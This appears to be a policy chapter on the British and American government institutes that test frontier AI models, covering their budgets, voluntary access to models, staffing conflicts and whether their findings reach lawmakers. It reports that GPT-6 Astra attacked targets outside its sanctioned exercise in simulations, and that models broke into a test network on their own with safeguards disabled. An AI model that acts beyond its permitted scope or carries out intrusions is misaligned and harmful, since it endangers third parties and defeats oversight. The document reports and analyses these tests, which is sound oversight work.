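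An AI licensing agency would find it harder to copy the FDA's supply of independent experts. Universities and teaching hospitals train doctors and statisticians who know enough to contradict a drug company and do not need a job there. The FDA's advisers come from this group, as do its critics, including the three advisers who resigned over its approval of aducanumab. Much of the knowledge about the most advanced AI models exists only inside the companies that build them. Besides the legal power to withhold approval, an AI agency would first need public funding for outside researchers to study these models and a rule giving them access, so that there were enough independent experts to staff its reviews and notice when the reviews went wrong.

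## Government institutes that test AI models

The British and American governments employ people who study the most advanced AI models but don't work for the companies that build them. Each government created an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and both institutes have since changed their names and emphasis.

The British body is now the AI Security Institute, a directorate of the government's science department. It studies what advanced AI can do, develops ways to reduce the risks, and works with companies and other governments to influence how AI develops. The American body belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell,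 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

| | British institute | American center |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
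| Leadership in November 2026 | Two directors | An acting director, who also runs the parent institute |
| Test reports | Published | No longer published |
| Power to block a model's release | None | None |

### What government testers find

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, shows what such a laboratory can add. The institute built a simulated company network that had passed a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in, and tested whether three OpenAI models could break in without human help. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took just over five hours and cost about $50 in computing.

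This was easier than a real attack because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Twelve successes in 12 attempts also don't prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of the same result.

OpenAI had already given both models its own "Critical" rating for cyber risk, and the institute said its result supported that rating. The test did not correct the company's judgment, but confirmation is still useful because a company that wants to avoid regulation could understate a model's abilities, and one that wants to impress customers could overstate them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest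 cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The advice is not binding, but it shows that the finding reached the part of government that could use it.

The institute also publishes results that a company would probably rather not advertise. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests from before the model's public release. The researchers gave the model a cybersecurity exercise, used other AI models to simulate its environment, and watched whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. GPT-6 Astra did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The institute published this in September and still had access to OpenAI's next model for the December report, so the unfavorable finding did not end the relationship. Outsiders cannot know whether the institute has softened or withheld other findings.

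### Companies choose what to share

No law in either country requires a company to hand over a model for these tests. Under President Joe Biden, leading American developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the new institute. Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order directed agencies to ask developers to voluntarily submit their top models for cybersecurity tests before release. In September, President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported that his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

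Events that month showed how easily the British institute can lose access to new models. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time the company had bypassed it. Then the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British testers until American authorities had examined them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, quotes a senior American official as saying that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

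A British minister who relies on the institute therefore depends on both the companies and the American government. The American government has its own reasons for holding a model back, such as wanting to see the model's military uses first, and these may have nothing to do with protecting a company.

Voluntary access would distort the institute's findings even if its tests were perfect. If a developer built ten models, three of them dangerous, and submitted only the seven it trusted, the institute would find no dangerous models. OpenAI does not appear to have done this, given what the institute reported about its models, but the published reports do not rule it out for other companies.

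The institute has more freedom with open-weight models, which anyone can download. It needed no developer's permission to compare two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with leading closed models. The two open models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months the institute measured through most of 2025. The institute can buy access to the public version of a closed model, as any customer can. But only the developer can supply a closed model before release or with its safeguards off, and the December test needed the safeguards off.

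### Who can stop a model

Neither body can block a model's release the way the FDA can block a drug's. The American government did force two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, but it used export controls. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the government had first threatened Anthropic with controls after learning that a foreign entity had access to its Mythos model. The White House said the entity had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. The dispute seems to have begun over who could use the model rather than over a laboratory finding.

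Commerce Department teams led the technical talks that brought the models back, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The National Security Agency, the Treasury and several White House offices also took part. The center's staff may have advised them, but political leaders made the decision. Those leaders could ignore any advice and did not have to publish their reasons.

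Congress has not yet established the center in law. The bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June 2026 would do so and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal year 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call, though Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the sum "insufficient" for the center's duties and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, which would exceed the British institute's budget. He withdrew that amendment, along with one to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire, because nobody yet knew the right figures.

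The committee also voted 29–0 to make permanent a program that gives academic researchers computing power for AI. Obernolte said he worried that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. Such a program could train people who can check both the companies and the government's testers.

Britain's institute has no statute of its own either. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. One difficulty is that the companies it studies are mostly foreign and cooperate by choice. Legal power to demand models would end its reliance on their goodwill, but the institute could lose early access if companies responded by releasing models in Britain later or sharing only what the law required.

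### Pay, recruits and later jobs

Institutes that test AI models need staff whom AI companies also want to hire. Britain exempted its institute from the usual limits on civil service pay, Transformer reports, and the institute has recruited from the companies. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, came from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

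People also move the other way. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left government in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung's next outside post was a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, a think tank, alongside a new role as the British institute's vice-chair.

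No study has tested whether these moves affect the results. The testers are in a similar position to the patent examiners and credit analysts, because the companies whose products they judge are also their most likely future employers. Publication offers some protection, because a favor to a company is harder to hide in a published test than in a confidential bank rating, if outsiders can run a similar test.

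General rules for government employees cover many of the conflicts. In the United States, a criminal law bars officials from working on a matter that could affect their finances, such as testing a model from a company whose shares they own, unless the holding is small or they get a waiver. Ethics regulations also normally keep them out of matters involving a former employer for a year. British civil servants must declare shareholdings that their position could benefit, and follow instructions about keeping or selling them. The government can also delay or set conditions on jobs they want to take after leaving.

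These rules are harder to apply in a small laboratory than in a large department. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a researcher who has just left OpenAI would have to sit out tests of the models she understands best for a year, and by then the company would have replaced most of them. She could instead design tests that apply to every company, while someone else tests OpenAI's models and signs the report. The laboratory would then keep some of her knowledge without asking her to judge her former colleagues.

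The problem is more acute with secondments. The British science department, which houses the institute, runs year-long fellowships that bring people from industry into the public sector. These fellows pose the same risk as engineers on loan to a revived Office of Technology Assessment. A cooling-off rule cannot help, because the fellows have not left their companies. The department would need to keep them out of decisions about their employers from the first day.

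The clearest recent test of British safeguards involved the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder that does not test AI models. Matt Clifford, who had helped organize the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, was chair of ARIA when he joined Anthropic in 2026. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that the safeguards lasted five days before he resigned as chair, and that members of Parliament wanted to know how anyone had cleared the conflict. The episode suggests that officials approved an arrangement that could not withstand public scrutiny.

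The British institute's closeness to industry is partly deliberate. It has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, which builds frontier models. Joint research can show testers how a company works, which they need to know to design good tests, but it also creates the friendly, repeated contact that Kwak thought had softened bank regulators. Leung's former roles created a different tension, because she advised the prime minister on AI while she was the institute's technology chief. The government credits her with establishing "AI Growth Zones" for the industry. Someone with both jobs can take test results straight to the prime minister but also has a stake in the industry's expansion.

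### The disputes over Paul Christiano and Collin Burns

In April 2024 the Commerce Department made Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the American institute. He had led work at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions, and founded a nonprofit that studies the same problem. To take the job, he gave up a seat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors. A month earlier, VentureBeat had reported, citing unnamed sources, that some employees of the parent institute were threatening to resign over the expected appointment because they feared his links to effective altruism would compromise its objectivity.

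Paul Winfree, a former adviser in the first Trump administration, attacked the institute that October in the National Review article *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency*. He cited Christiano's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover that leaves most humans dead, and called such thinking "apocalyptic." He objected that Congress had never authorized the institute and that the administration had taken $10 million for it from a fund for modernizing government technology. AI companies had just asked Congress to write the institute into law, which Winfree called "classic regulatory capture."

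The two main complaints are hard to reconcile, because an industry that wants an indulgent regulator is unlikely to choose an official who thinks AI might kill most people. Winfree could argue that fear of AI leads to rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow, but the institute had no power to make rules. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the companies' letter shows at most what they wanted. They may have expected credible tests to reassure customers, or preferred voluntary testing to a regulator with the power to say no. In 2026, OpenAI was still asking for more money and support for the center.

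Christiano's opinion about catastrophe could still have affected his work, mainly by influencing which tests he chose. A researcher worried about AI takeover will test whether a model deceives its users, while one who is not may spend the money on testing for bias or fraud. Publishing the methods lets skeptics see that choice and rerun the tests. Winfree's legal complaint is also weaker now that Congress has appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026.

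In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed Burns out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. A Commerce official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

The administration was then in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI, so the decision is hard to read as a normal conflict-of-interest ruling. A neutral rule would also have applied to Burns's time at OpenAI, and could have kept him out of Anthropic's tests while letting him run the rest of the center. His replacement, Chris Fall, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science and had no AI company on his résumé. Fall resigned after three months, and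 Arvind Raman, the head of the parent institute, took over as acting director, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### Whether the findings reach lawmakers

British lawmakers, the companies' critics and rival scientists can all read the institute's reports. The journal *Science* published the institute's study of how AI models persuade people, so expert reviewers examined that work too. The institute's directors can also address the government openly, as they did in the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which the institute published on November 30, 2026. However, ministers have much more direct access to the staff than ordinary members of Parliament do.

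In the United States this channel has narrowed. The center stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why. Former officials told ABC News that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House to work under science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Cairncross's office also reportedly asked companies to withhold their models from the British testers.

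Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Both could happen. But the administration also forced Anthropic's models offline, so it does not always side with the industry, and political control could also make findings too harsh on a company the president dislikes. Without published reports, lawmakers could not detect bias in either direction.

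Car safety officials, by contrast, share their crash-test data with the public. AI tests can contain details that would help an attacker, so publishing them in full may be unwise. Regardless of who supervises the center's staff, Congress could instead require it to send complete results to the science committees of both chambers and publish a summary. The committees would then need aides who could understand the results.
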